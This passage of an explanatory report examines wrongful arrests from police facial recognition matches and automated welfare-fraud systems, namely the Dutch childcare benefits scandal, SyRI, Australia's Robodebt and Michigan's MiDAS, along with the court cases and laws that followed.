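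Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail after Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, identified him as the man who had presented a fraudulent cheque at a bank. Prosecutors dropped the charges when Osorio showed that he had not been there. Osorio sued Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the case on 6 November 2026. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

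The judge also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, a doctrine that protects officials from paying damages unless they have violated clearly established law. The ruling only allowed the suit to continue, and no court has found that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. It does not bind other judges, but if appeal courts agree with it, officers elsewhere will find it harder to argue that the law was unclear.

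Osorio's complaint, like Williams's, describes a detective ignoring a rule. Florence's own policy treats a match only as a lead. A model policy for the state's police likewise says that a match alone does not establish probable cause (Kentucky League of Cities, 2025). Osorio's case may add consequences for officers who disregard such policies.

Woodruff also sued the detective who had prepared the warrant for her arrest. In the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but ruled for the detective. Levy decided after both sides had gathered evidence, while Meredith was considering only whether Osorio's claims could go ahead, so Osorio could still lose at that later stage. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to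 training* (Burt, 2026) reports that another suit, against police in Reno, Nevada, may depend on how the department trained its officers.

### Why nobody knows the true number

In April 2026 Yu and Wessler, two lawyers at the ACLU, listed 14 people whom American police had wrongly arrested because of false matches. Lineups based on a match contributed to at least seven of the arrests. By June the usual figure was 15, as in Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The April list does not include Osorio or "Nick", a 38-year-old father whose arrest by sheriff's officers in Jacksonville came to light in September (Payne, 2026, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*). Adding those two to the 14 gives at least 16 publicly reported cases.

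The true number of wrongful arrests is almost certainly higher. The ACLU's list has only one person from New York City, Trevis Williams, but the Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven such arrests there. Police often do not tell defendants that they ran a facial recognition search. A Washington Post investigation found this in departments across the country, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the detective told the court only that police had "identified" her. Almost five years passed between her arrest and the ACLU's announcement. A defendant who pleads guilty to a lesser charge to get out of jail may never find out how police got their name.

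Even with a complete list of wrongful arrests, researchers could not calculate an error rate without knowing how many searches police run, how often the culprit is in the database and how often detectives pursue the wrong candidate. No public national record contains these figures, and some searches, like the one that named Kimberlee Williams, take place outside police departments. Sixteen wrongful arrests could come from a few thousand searches or from several million. Detroit's former police chief once said that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it by itself, but he was not citing a controlled test.

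In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, found in laboratory tests that false matches were most common for people from West and East Africa and East Asia and least common for people from Eastern Europe. The rates could differ between countries by a factor of 100. NIST used good photographs and no surveillance video. According to Biometric Update, the best programs now show very small differences between groups in NIST's tests. But police may be using older programs, and even a good program can fail on a blurry still.

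Most of the known victims are Black, which is one reason campaigners have presented wrongful arrests as a problem of racial bias. But Kimberlee Williams and Robert Dillon, a Florida man who sued in June 2026, are white. Biometric Update suggests that more cases like Dillon's could weaken the argument about bias and provoke more outrage. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, police used a facial recognition match and a lineup to accuse Dillon of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. A rule against arrests based only on a match and a lineup would have protected both him and Robert Williams, whatever the software's error rates for each racial group.

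### When the match is correct

Nathan Freed Wessler, one of the lawyers who represented Robert Williams, calls facial recognition "both dangerous when it works and dangerous when it doesn't work". Wrongful arrests illustrate only the second danger. If police used the software to list everyone at a protest and identified every person correctly, nobody on the list could point to an error, as a wrongly arrested person can with an alibi or dismissed charges. Most would never know they were on it. Detroit's restrictions, which cover lineups and warrants, would not protect them.

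New Orleans became the main American example of police scanning crowds with facial recognition. In January 2025 Laperruque wrote that there were no documented cases in the US. Four months later the Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts since early 2023 from a private network of more than 200 cameras. The cameras compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent any match and its location to officers' phones. The city's 2022 ordinance allowed searches for particular suspects in violent crimes but did not provide for continuous scanning of the street. The police superintendent had paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

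The harm from live scanning is diffuse, but some laws address it. Montana and Utah require a warrant for many facial recognition searches, which makes it harder for police to identify people at a protest or outside a place of worship. However, Utah's law has an exception for threats of violent felonies, which Laperruque thinks could allow police to scan crowds in some cases.

Surveillance can provoke public anger even without a wrongful arrest. Many states acted on surveillance technology in 2026 after an uproar over cameras made by Flock, a company known for its licence-plate readers, according to *State-Level Criminal Justice Progress in 2026* (Vera Institute of Justice, 2026). In September members of Congress revived a bill that would require federal agencies to get explicit permission from Congress before using biometric surveillance, according to *US lawmakers revive broader federal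 biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026). The bill would apply to these systems regardless of their accuracy.

The European Union restricted live facial recognition without having had a wrongful arrest as prominent as Robert Williams's. Its AI Act bans police from using the technology in public places except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. When the European Commission proposed the ban in April 2021, it wrote that live identification could make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from joining protests. The ban took effect in February 2025 but covers only live identification. A search like the one in Detroit, which used a still from a five-month-old recording, falls under the Act's separate rules for high-risk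 systems.

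## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2012 Chermaine Leysner, a student in the Netherlands with three children under six, received a letter from the tax authority telling her to repay the childcare allowance she had received since 2008. The bill was more than €100,000. Heikkilä (2022), in *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, reports that the ordeal lasted nine years. Leysner suffered from depression and burnout, separated from her children's father, and at times had to send her son to school with a hole in his shoe.

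Between 2012 and 2018 the authority wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023). Politicians across Europe cite the affair as a warning about algorithms, because the authority used a computer model to pick out suspicious applications. But it launched the model in 2013, the year after Leysner, the scandal's best-known victim, got her letter. Heikkilä says it is unclear why she was picked out, though an earlier selection system may have been responsible.

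### How a small error became a demand for the whole sum

Dutch parents who work or study can claim part of their childcare costs from the state, and about 583,000 households do. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the state covers up to 96% of the cost for a low-income family and a third for a high-income one. The state pays in advance, partly based on estimates, and works out the correct amount afterwards, so overpayments are common. When the authority settled the accounts in 2008, half of all applicants had received too much, according to *The exhibition texts in English* from the Dutch tax museum (bdmuseum.nl).

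The authority adopted what people later called the "all-or-nothing" position, under which parents who failed to meet a condition in full could lose the whole benefit, although it could have reclaimed only the overpaid part. A missing signature on the childcare contract or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own share was enough. For example, if childcare cost a low-income family €10,000 a year, the state might pay €9,600 and the parents owe €400. If the parents paid only €300, the authority could demand all €9,600 back. A high-income family that made the same mistake would owe about €3,333, because it had received a smaller benefit.

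Officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the error. If that parent also had to repay more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking. The parent then had to repay the whole debt at once, with no right to pay in instalments. Amnesty International says the authority also had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods. This gave it a reason to make large claims whether or not they were correct.

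### The risk classification model

The model selected applications for officials to check. The fullest description of it is in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, on the tax authority's use of nationality data. The tax authority trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Training produced a scorecard of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, each worth a number of points. The model used these points to give every new application a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month, officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand.

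One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being Dutch raised the score, though a high score required other indicators. The surviving records show that the authority used the indicator from March 2016 until October 2018, and the authority says it started in 2013. It removed the indicator after retraining showed that citizenship no longer helped predict errors.

Officials could not see why the model had selected an application, much as the Detroit detectives in Robert Williams's case received a face match without its confidence score. The authority could withhold a selected parent's payment and ask for documents. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

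The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the citizenship indicator unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends largely on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for that. The state secretary for finance accepted the regulator's conclusions in July 2020, according to a later letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Yet in August 2021 the government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International rightly rejected this argument, because a model that adds points for not being Dutch sorts people by nationality, even if it ignores which other nationality they hold.

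The scorecards show that the model counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport simply as Dutch. Many accounts also get this wrong. Bouwmeester, Heikkilä and The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* all write that the model treated dual nationality as a sign of fraud. The authority did unlawfully keep records of second nationalities, and its fraud investigators searched for people by nationality. In one case, an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. They did so by querying a database and did not use the risk model.

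Ethnic profiling may still have affected the model indirectly. The authority kept a secret blacklist of possible fraudsters, and Heikkilä reports that being on it raised a parent's risk score. An audit found that the authority had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance".

### How much of the damage came from the model

Amnesty International itself calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. The number of applications it selected supports the word "small". At 100 a month, officials would have received about 7,200 applications from the model between 2013 and 2018. Even if each had led to a false accusation against a different parent, that would be little more than a quarter of the 26,000. This ceiling is rough because the authority also said that officials checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8, and there may have been more than 100 of those in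 some months.

Parents could also come under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used, since the team the authority formed in 2013 to fight organised fraud concentrated on childcare organisations. In 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the Dutch government, criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families.

The recovery rules explain most of the financial damage, and the model helps to explain who suffered it. Without the model, officials would have chosen which applications to check in some other way, and parents who had made small errors would still have lost everything, though perhaps fewer of them would have been immigrants. If officials had used the model but recovered money in proportion to the error, a parent whom the model selected unfairly would have faced a delay, some paperwork and a modest bill. That would still have been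 discrimination, but parents would rarely have lost their homes because of it.

A Norwegian scandal that Bouwmeester compares with the Dutch one supports this view. Norway's welfare agency misapplied European rules on social security for years, wrongly demanding repayment from at least 2,400 people and contributing to 80 wrongful fraud convictions. Bouwmeester attributes these errors to national law that conflicted with European rules and does not mention an algorithm. (Australia's Robodebt, another of Bouwmeester's comparisons, did depend on automated calculation.)

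### Who made the rules so harsh

The best-known alternative to Amnesty International's account is a book by the journalist Jesse Frederik, *Zo hadden we het niet bedoeld* ("That's Not What We Meant"). The title of an earlier article by Frederik describes the affair as having tens of thousands of victims but no culprits. Castelein's (2021) review of the book describes a system in which many organisations each had a narrow responsibility, rules kept leading to more rules, and few people could understand the result. In this account the harm was unintended. When the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, debated the scandal, the MP Dijkhoff said that the facts did not show a handful of villains carrying out a malicious plan. Dijkhoff spoke for the prime minister's party, which had an interest in that conclusion.

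There is good evidence that the law and the courts caused much of the harm. Dutch social security laws generally include a hardship clause, which lets officials soften a decision that would be unreasonable in a particular case. The childcare benefits legislation had none, although the Council of State, which advises on bills, had warned that leaving it out could lead to grave injustices. The Council also contains the country's highest administrative court, which for years upheld the strict reading of the law and overruled lower courts that tried to be more lenient.

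Parliament made enforcement harsher still in 2013, after a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Within six months of the debate on this fraud, both chambers had unanimously passed a tougher law. The state secretary for finance had warned that strict rules could hurt innocent people, but most MPs who took part in the debate wanted stricter ones. In *Hoe de obsessie met fraudebestrijding en bedrijfsmatig werken de overheid corrumpeerde*, an essay on Frederik's book, Van Stokkom (2023) points to the mistaken belief that tougher enforcement would pay for itself many times over.

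The Bulgarian fraud is a better example of a focusing event than most of the cases that campaigners use against algorithms. It was visible, had obvious culprits, and quickly produced a law. The people that law put at risk were statistical victims, honest parents who would one day make a mistake on a form. Castelein asks whether the attention to the Bulgarians led to disproportionate measures, and cites a parliamentary committee's conclusion that when politicians and the media focus on incidents, agencies can become defensive in ways that harm citizens. But the fraud did not create the harsh regime, since the all-or-nothing position and Leysner's letter both came before it.

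Frederik's title is harder to defend for the later years of the scandal. In 2013, 2015 and 2017 the ombudsman reported on the effects of reclaiming benefits, and in 2016 and 2017 four public bodies, including the ombudsman, warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. An official advisory committee concluded that the benefits office had deliberately pushed enforcement to its limits and past them. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* blames a political climate in which officials treated poor people and immigrants as suspects, and notes that the tax authority received a larger budget on condition that it reduce fraud. Perhaps nobody intended to ruin families, but by 2017 the people responsible for the system could have read that it was doing so.

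### The cabinet's fall and what it paid for

In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and ruled that the law allowed the authority to reclaim a proportionate amount. The courts thus began to correct the most damaging part of the system before the public learned in November that the authority had used a biased algorithm.

A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Mark Rutte remained prime minister after elections, and OpenGlobalRights complains that the same parties continued to govern with much the same approach.

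The Dutch state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By May 2026 it had spent more than €9 billion on compensation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026). An estimate from July 2025 put the final cost at €14 billion. The privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million for its blacklist. Amnesty International objected in 2021 that the compensation scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination.

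Duties to assess algorithms before use have made much less progress. On 5 April 2022 the Dutch House of Representatives adopted a motion asking the government to require a human rights impact assessment before public bodies use algorithms "to make evaluations or decisions about people" (quoted from ECNL's *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI*, 2022). The motion also asked that public bodies publish the assessments where possible.

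As Kingdon's account would predict, researchers at Utrecht University had already developed an assessment for the interior ministry before MPs asked for one. In this assessment, known by its Dutch initials, IAMA, officials explain why they want the algorithm, what data it will use, how people will supervise and overrule it, and which human rights it could affect. Utrecht University's *Dutch House of Representatives endorses mandatory use of Human Rights and Algorithms* presents the motion as a way to prevent another benefits scandal.

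An assessment in 2013 would probably have exposed the citizenship indicator, since it includes direct questions about data and discrimination. It might also have led someone to ask what would happen to parents after they were selected, but it could not have added a hardship clause to the law.

### Which measures are binding

A motion tells the government what the chamber wants but creates no legal duty. The government also runs a public register where agencies describe the algorithms they use. After the cabinet resigned, OpenGlobalRights reported that the government had promised to make both registration and impact assessments compulsory. In July 2025 the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was still calling for compulsory registration (*Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*, 2025).

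A bill on honest mistakes comes closer to addressing the main cause of the damage. *Van Hijum proposes law ending sanctions for "honest mistakes"* (DutchNews.nl, 2025) reports that the bill would reduce penalties for breaking social security rules, let agencies give more warnings before imposing sanctions, and shorten the period for reclaiming overpayments from 20 years to five. These changes would apply whether an official or a program finds the mistake.

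| Measure | Is it binding on Dutch public bodies? |
|---|---|
| October 2019 rulings on proportionate recovery | Yes |
| Data protection law, which the regulator used against the tax authority | Yes, and it already applied during the scandal |
| Impact assessment motion, April 2022 | No, because a motion is only a request to the government |
| Algorithm register | Not when the regulator called for compulsory registration in July 2025 |
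| Bill on honest mistakes, announced in July 2025 | Only if both chambers pass it and it takes effect |
| Discrimination test | No, because the government chose in May 2026 to keep it voluntary |

In the discrimination test, staff of a public body meet for four sessions to look for ways their procedures could treat people unfairly because of their background. A state commission that parliament set up after the scandal developed the test, and MPs said all public service providers should use it. In May 2026 the home affairs minister, Pieter Heerma, refused to make it compulsory, arguing that it was too new, that compulsion could weaken its effect, and that some organisations already had their own versions. About 40 bodies had used it in the previous six months. The ministry plans to spend €4.3 million on promoting it by 2030. The state has spent about 2,000 times that amount on compensation.

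Heerma's argument has some force, because staff may treat a mandatory exercise as a form to fill in. But not all public bodies learned from the scandal on their own. The agency that pays student grants used an algorithm that disproportionately flagged students from areas with many immigrants, and in 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay them. That July, the regulator warned that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

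The register has grown even though registration is voluntary. By April 2026 it listed more than 1,300 algorithms from over 500 public bodies, according to the government's news site Digital Government. Nobody can say what share that is, because the total number of algorithms these bodies use is unknown. An official quoted by Digital Government calls registration "just the starting point", since someone still has to ask whether an agency assessed the risks in time or should stop using the algorithm. In July 2026 the Netherlands also introduced a technical standard that organisations can use to test profiling algorithms for bias and manage discrimination.

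### SyRI, which a court stopped without a named victim

Another Dutch dispute about algorithms and welfare fraud concerned System Risk Indication (SyRI), which public bodies could use to combine data on people's work, benefits and taxes and produce a list of people to investigate. They used it only in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, as The Correspondent's *Can you expect algorithms to be unbiased?* points out. The harm was diffuse, since most residents would never have known that their data was being analysed.

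Campaign groups challenged SyRI in court and did not have to prove that it had harmed a particular person. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private and family life, and the government had to stop using the system. The court noted that SyRI could make biased connections based on income or an immigrant background.

The judgment came five months before the regulator's report on childcare benefits and almost a year before the cabinet fell. It shows that courts can address diffuse harm if organisations can sue and the law protects something, such as privacy, that people can lose without losing money. Those conditions do not hold everywhere. In the United States, people generally have to show a concrete injury of their own before a federal court will hear their claim.

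The SyRI judgment ended the use of a system but led to no compensation. The childcare scandal brought down a cabinet and cost billions in compensation, but several proposed safeguards remained voluntary. Neither case ended the political demand for fraud detection. After the cabinet resigned, parliament was still considering a bill that opponents called "Super-SyRI", which would let public and private organisations combine even more data to fight serious crime.

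### The claimed influence on the EU's AI Act

In March 2022 Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commission's top digital official, told the European Parliament that the Dutch scandal was what every government should fear. She presented the AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating, as a way to make public use of AI trustworthy. Leysner's story also reached Maryland's legislature, where Heikkilä's article about her was part of the testimony in 2025.

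The Act's high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, even if an official makes the final decision. The Act would therefore probably cover a model like the Dutch one. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and design the system so that people can supervise it.

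The childcare scandal probably did not put benefits on the list. The Commission's white paper on AI had named social security as a possible high-risk area in February 2020, before the Dutch regulator or the parliamentary committee had reported. The Commission's proposal of April 2021, which included benefits, came three months after the Dutch cabinet fell. By then, the scandal had given politicians a powerful argument for including them.

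There is stronger evidence that the scandal influenced the AI Act's duty to assess impacts on fundamental rights. The Commission's proposal put most duties on the companies that supply AI. Renske Leijten, a Dutch MP who helped to uncover the scandal, objected that the harm had come from a government. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament's negotiating team, wanted public bodies to assess the effects on people's rights and publish the results. The final Act requires public bodies to assess these effects before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The timing, citations and content are all consistent with the scandal having influenced this duty, but groups such as ECNL were campaigning for the same duty, so MEPs might have added it anyway.

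Van Sparrentak also wanted to ban fraud prediction based on profiling, but the scandal had less effect there. The Act lists benefits systems as high-risk, which lets governments keep using them under conditions. The Act's assessment duty is also narrower than the one Dutch MPs asked for in 2022, which would have covered any algorithm used to judge people, including simple formulas that do not count as AI.

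The high-risk duties were due to apply to benefits systems in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefits systems and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). According to Digital Government, the Dutch government had already updated its own impact assessment in February 2026 to fit the Act. Agencies can use it now, but the European duty to assess a new benefits model will not begin until December 2027, almost seven years after the cabinet resigned.

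## Robodebt and other automated benefit debts

The Dutch tax authority used software to choose which parents to check. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, software also calculated the debts, and the method was wrong. Centrelink, the benefits agency, compared the wages people had reported while on benefits with their tax records, as Johnson and Harradine (2024) explain in *Automated decision-making*. People reported their wages every fortnight, but the tax records usually gave only a yearly total, so the software divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

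### How averaging created a debt

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly reports earning nothing while on benefits. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over the whole year, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work.

Suppose also, using illustrative rates, that people can earn $150 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and then lose 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The software calculates that she was $850 over the limit and should have received $425 less each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $5,525, although she owes nothing.

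The same calculation gives the right answer for some people. The table compares three people who each earned $26,000 in the year, received a benefit of $550 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, and reported no income during those fortnights.

| When the person earned the money | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the 13 fortnights without benefits | $0 | $5,525 |
| Evenly through the year | $5,525 | $5,525 |
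| Only in the 13 fortnights on benefits | $7,150 | $5,525 |

The first person is honest and the third has hidden $26,000, but a yearly total cannot show the difference. Averaging is reliable only when income is steady, and students, casual workers and people who have just lost a job rarely have steady incomes. Payslips or bank records could have shown who had underreported income, but Centrelink left it to recipients to find them, sometimes for jobs they had left years before.

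A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later examined the scheme. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Clerks using the same formula would have reached the same wrong figures, but they could also have phoned employers, and it would have taken a great many of them to match the software's output. The scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016, according to LSJ, the journal of a lawyers' association.

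Officials had expected to save $1.5 billion. *Robodebt*, a page by Australia's Greens party, reports that the scheme claimed $1.7 billion from 453,000 people, or about $3,750 each. It adds that the Royal Commission put the scheme's net cost to the government at $565 million, after refunds and other expenses.

### Warnings, rulings and test cases

In the first months of 2017, the government's own figures showed that many people who received a first letter owed nothing. That year Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped almost nobody except the person who had brought the case.

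In 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse from Melbourne, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. Centrelink dropped the debt before the court could rule on averaging. An agency can avoid an unwelcome precedent this way as long as it faces one claimant at a time. But Masterton's lawyers had a second client, Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken towards a debt. In November 2019, shortly after announcing that it would stop relying on averages alone, the government conceded her case, and the court declared the debt invalid.

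Masterton and Amato were identified victims, and their cases did more to end the scheme than two years of complaints and statistics. This was mainly because their debts required a court to consider a legal question that also affected hundreds of thousands of other people, rather than because the public sympathized with them.

The same month, lawyers filed a class action led by Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice chased for a debt of more than $14,000, Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. A year later the government agreed to repay $751 million it had unlawfully collected and to add $112 million in interest, according to a timeline by The Conversation. The $112 million also had to cover legal costs, the Human Rights Law Centre notes in *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Some reports put the 2020 payout at more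 than $1.8 billion, which probably includes unpaid debts the government cancelled.

### The Royal Commission

The Labor Party won power in 2022 from the coalition that had run Robodebt and set up the Royal Commission within months. Commissioner Catherine Holmes heard 115 witnesses and received 1,092 submissions, according to Information Age, a magazine for technology workers. The witnesses included mothers whose sons had died by suicide after Centrelink pursued them for debts. One of them, Jennifer Miller, had told her son's story to the press in early 2017, and the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards.

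Miller's experience suggests that a publicly identified victim is not enough to make a government act. The public knew of a death and journalists had connected it with the scheme, but ministers still defended the debts. Her testimony had a much larger official audience in 2023, when the ministers responsible were in opposition and the new government had strong reason to publicise their failure.

The Commission's July 2023 report also relied on evidence that no victim could have given. It found that people inside government had known from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law, as Schneider recounts in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

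After the report, Gordon Legal, the firm running the class action, appealed against the first settlement and added new claims. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation. It also set aside up to $60 million for administration and up to $13.5 million for legal costs, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*.

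The Federal Court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment would be $3,800. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

### What happened to the recommended law

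Two of the Commission's recommendations dealt with automated decisions in general. In Recommendation 17.1, the Commission asked the government to consider legislation to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. In Recommendation 17.2, it proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. On these two, it promised to consider a framework and an auditing agency, as iTnews reports in *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Because the Commission had asked the government only to "consider" legislation, ministers could accept Recommendation 17.1 without committing to a bill.

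The government then set aside more than $10 million for the framework and for the return of the Administrative Review Council, a watchdog that the coalition had abolished, according to Brookes's *Robodebt ruins*. From November 2024 to January 2025 officials asked the public what protections the framework should contain. They met 46 interested parties and received more than 40 submissions (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2024). In July 2026 six ministers listed their priorities for AI safety, one of which was to "develop a framework" for automated decisions in federal agencies (Rowland, Wells and colleagues, *AI Consumer safety priorities*). By then, three years after the Commission's report, the government had still not introduced a bill.

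Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced one on 7 September 2026. The OPAX summary of the *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* lists these duties for federal agencies:

- They would have to assess the risks before automating a significant decision.
- They would have to explain automated decisions to the people affected.
- In high-risk uses, a human would have to be able to overrule the software.
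- The public could consult a register of the systems in use, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman could audit them.

The first item is an advance duty and might have stopped Robodebt, because anyone assessing the scheme honestly would first have had to ask whether an average can prove a debt. But a bill from an independent MP rarely passes without the government's support, and by late November Chaney's had not progressed since its first day in the House of Representatives.

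Parliament dealt much faster with a bill to help the people Robodebt had already harmed. The government introduced the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill on 10 September, three days after Chaney's bill, and it passed both chambers by 17 September, according to OPAX's page on the bill. It was part of a plan, described in the Australian Government's *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, to stop the settlement payments from reducing people's benefits. Nobody had much reason to oppose it, whereas Chaney's bill would protect statistical victims but burden every agency that uses automation.

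Meanwhile, agencies kept automating decisions. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Kate Chaney MP describes an algorithm that determined older people's care funding for most of a year and that staff could not overrule. After complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only in aged care and only for results that were "clearly incorrect". In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of its most severe automated penalties for people on welfare. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of faulty software and failures to apply the law correctly (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*).

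### Michigan's MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, the US state of Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud in unemployment benefits. The software could issue a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. It treated deliberate and accidental errors in a claim alike, according to the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency's *Unemp. Benefit Reduction; Penalties* (2016). An honest mistake means repaying the money, while fraud can also bring a penalty of four times the sum, so a finding of fraud could raise the bill for a $1,000 overpayment to $5,000.

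As in the Netherlands, the agency had a financial interest in harsh findings. Its fund of penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Public also reported the most widely quoted error rate, 93%, which came from a review of only some of the cases.

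The full review, published in August 2017, gave a lower rate. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that the review covered 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. Officials reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 it had passed to an investigator. In total, about 44,000 findings, or 70%, were wrong.

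In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so these percentages do not mean that most of the accused owed nothing. In other reversed cases, the agency had counted wages that an employer reported for a whole quarter against weeks when the person had not earned them, which is essentially Robodebt's mistake. The 44% figure also shows that involving an official does not by itself make the findings reliable.

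Michigan banned fully automated findings fairly quickly. The agency stopped making them in August 2015, and Representative Roger Victory introduced a bill to prohibit them that October. The bill passed in December 2016, by 108 to 0 in the House and 37 to 0 in the Senate (MichiganVotes, *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522*).

Under the act, the agency may not base a finding of fraud "solely on a computer-identified discrepancy", and an employee must examine the facts and decide independently that the violation was deliberate (Michigan Legislature, 2016). To prove fraud over unreported earnings, the agency must also have the employer's weekly wage figures. According to the Senate Fiscal Agency's summary, the House bill would ban the agency from cutting benefits by spreading quarterly wages evenly. Michigan's legislators were voting against this kind of averaging in the same month that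 Robodebt was sending 20,000 notices a week.

Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman, Karl Williams and Teddy Broe sued the agency in 2015 on behalf of everyone in their position, arguing that it had denied them due process, the right to fair treatment before the state takes a person's property (Michigan Supreme Court, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2022). In 2019 the court limited the case to people whose money the state had first taken on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded many of the people accused through MiDAS in its first year and a half.

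The state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, had called the agency's conduct "egregious" in her election campaign, but she kept fighting the case (Michigan Public, 2022). In July 2022 the court ruled that the plaintiffs could seek damages under the state constitution. The state settled for $20 million that October (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022). A court approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began (Ford School).

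### What a known name added

None of the named plaintiffs in the litigation over MiDAS became a national figure, but Michigan passed a binding rule on automated decisions about 15 months after a legislator proposed one. Australia had nationally known victims, reports of suicides and a Royal Commission, but it still had no general law on automated decisions more than three years after the Commission reported.

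Michigan looks better in this comparison partly because its law was much easier to pass. The law covered one agency and one kind of decision, and it wrote into statute what the agency was already doing, as WGVU News noted in *Michigan bars adjudicating fraud cases without human OK* (2017). Chaney's bill would bind the whole federal government. The Michigan law still cost the state money, because it had to pay staff to examine cases and could expect to collect less in penalties. The 93% error rate probably did not prompt the Michigan bill, because Victory had introduced it more than a year before Michigan Public reported that figure.

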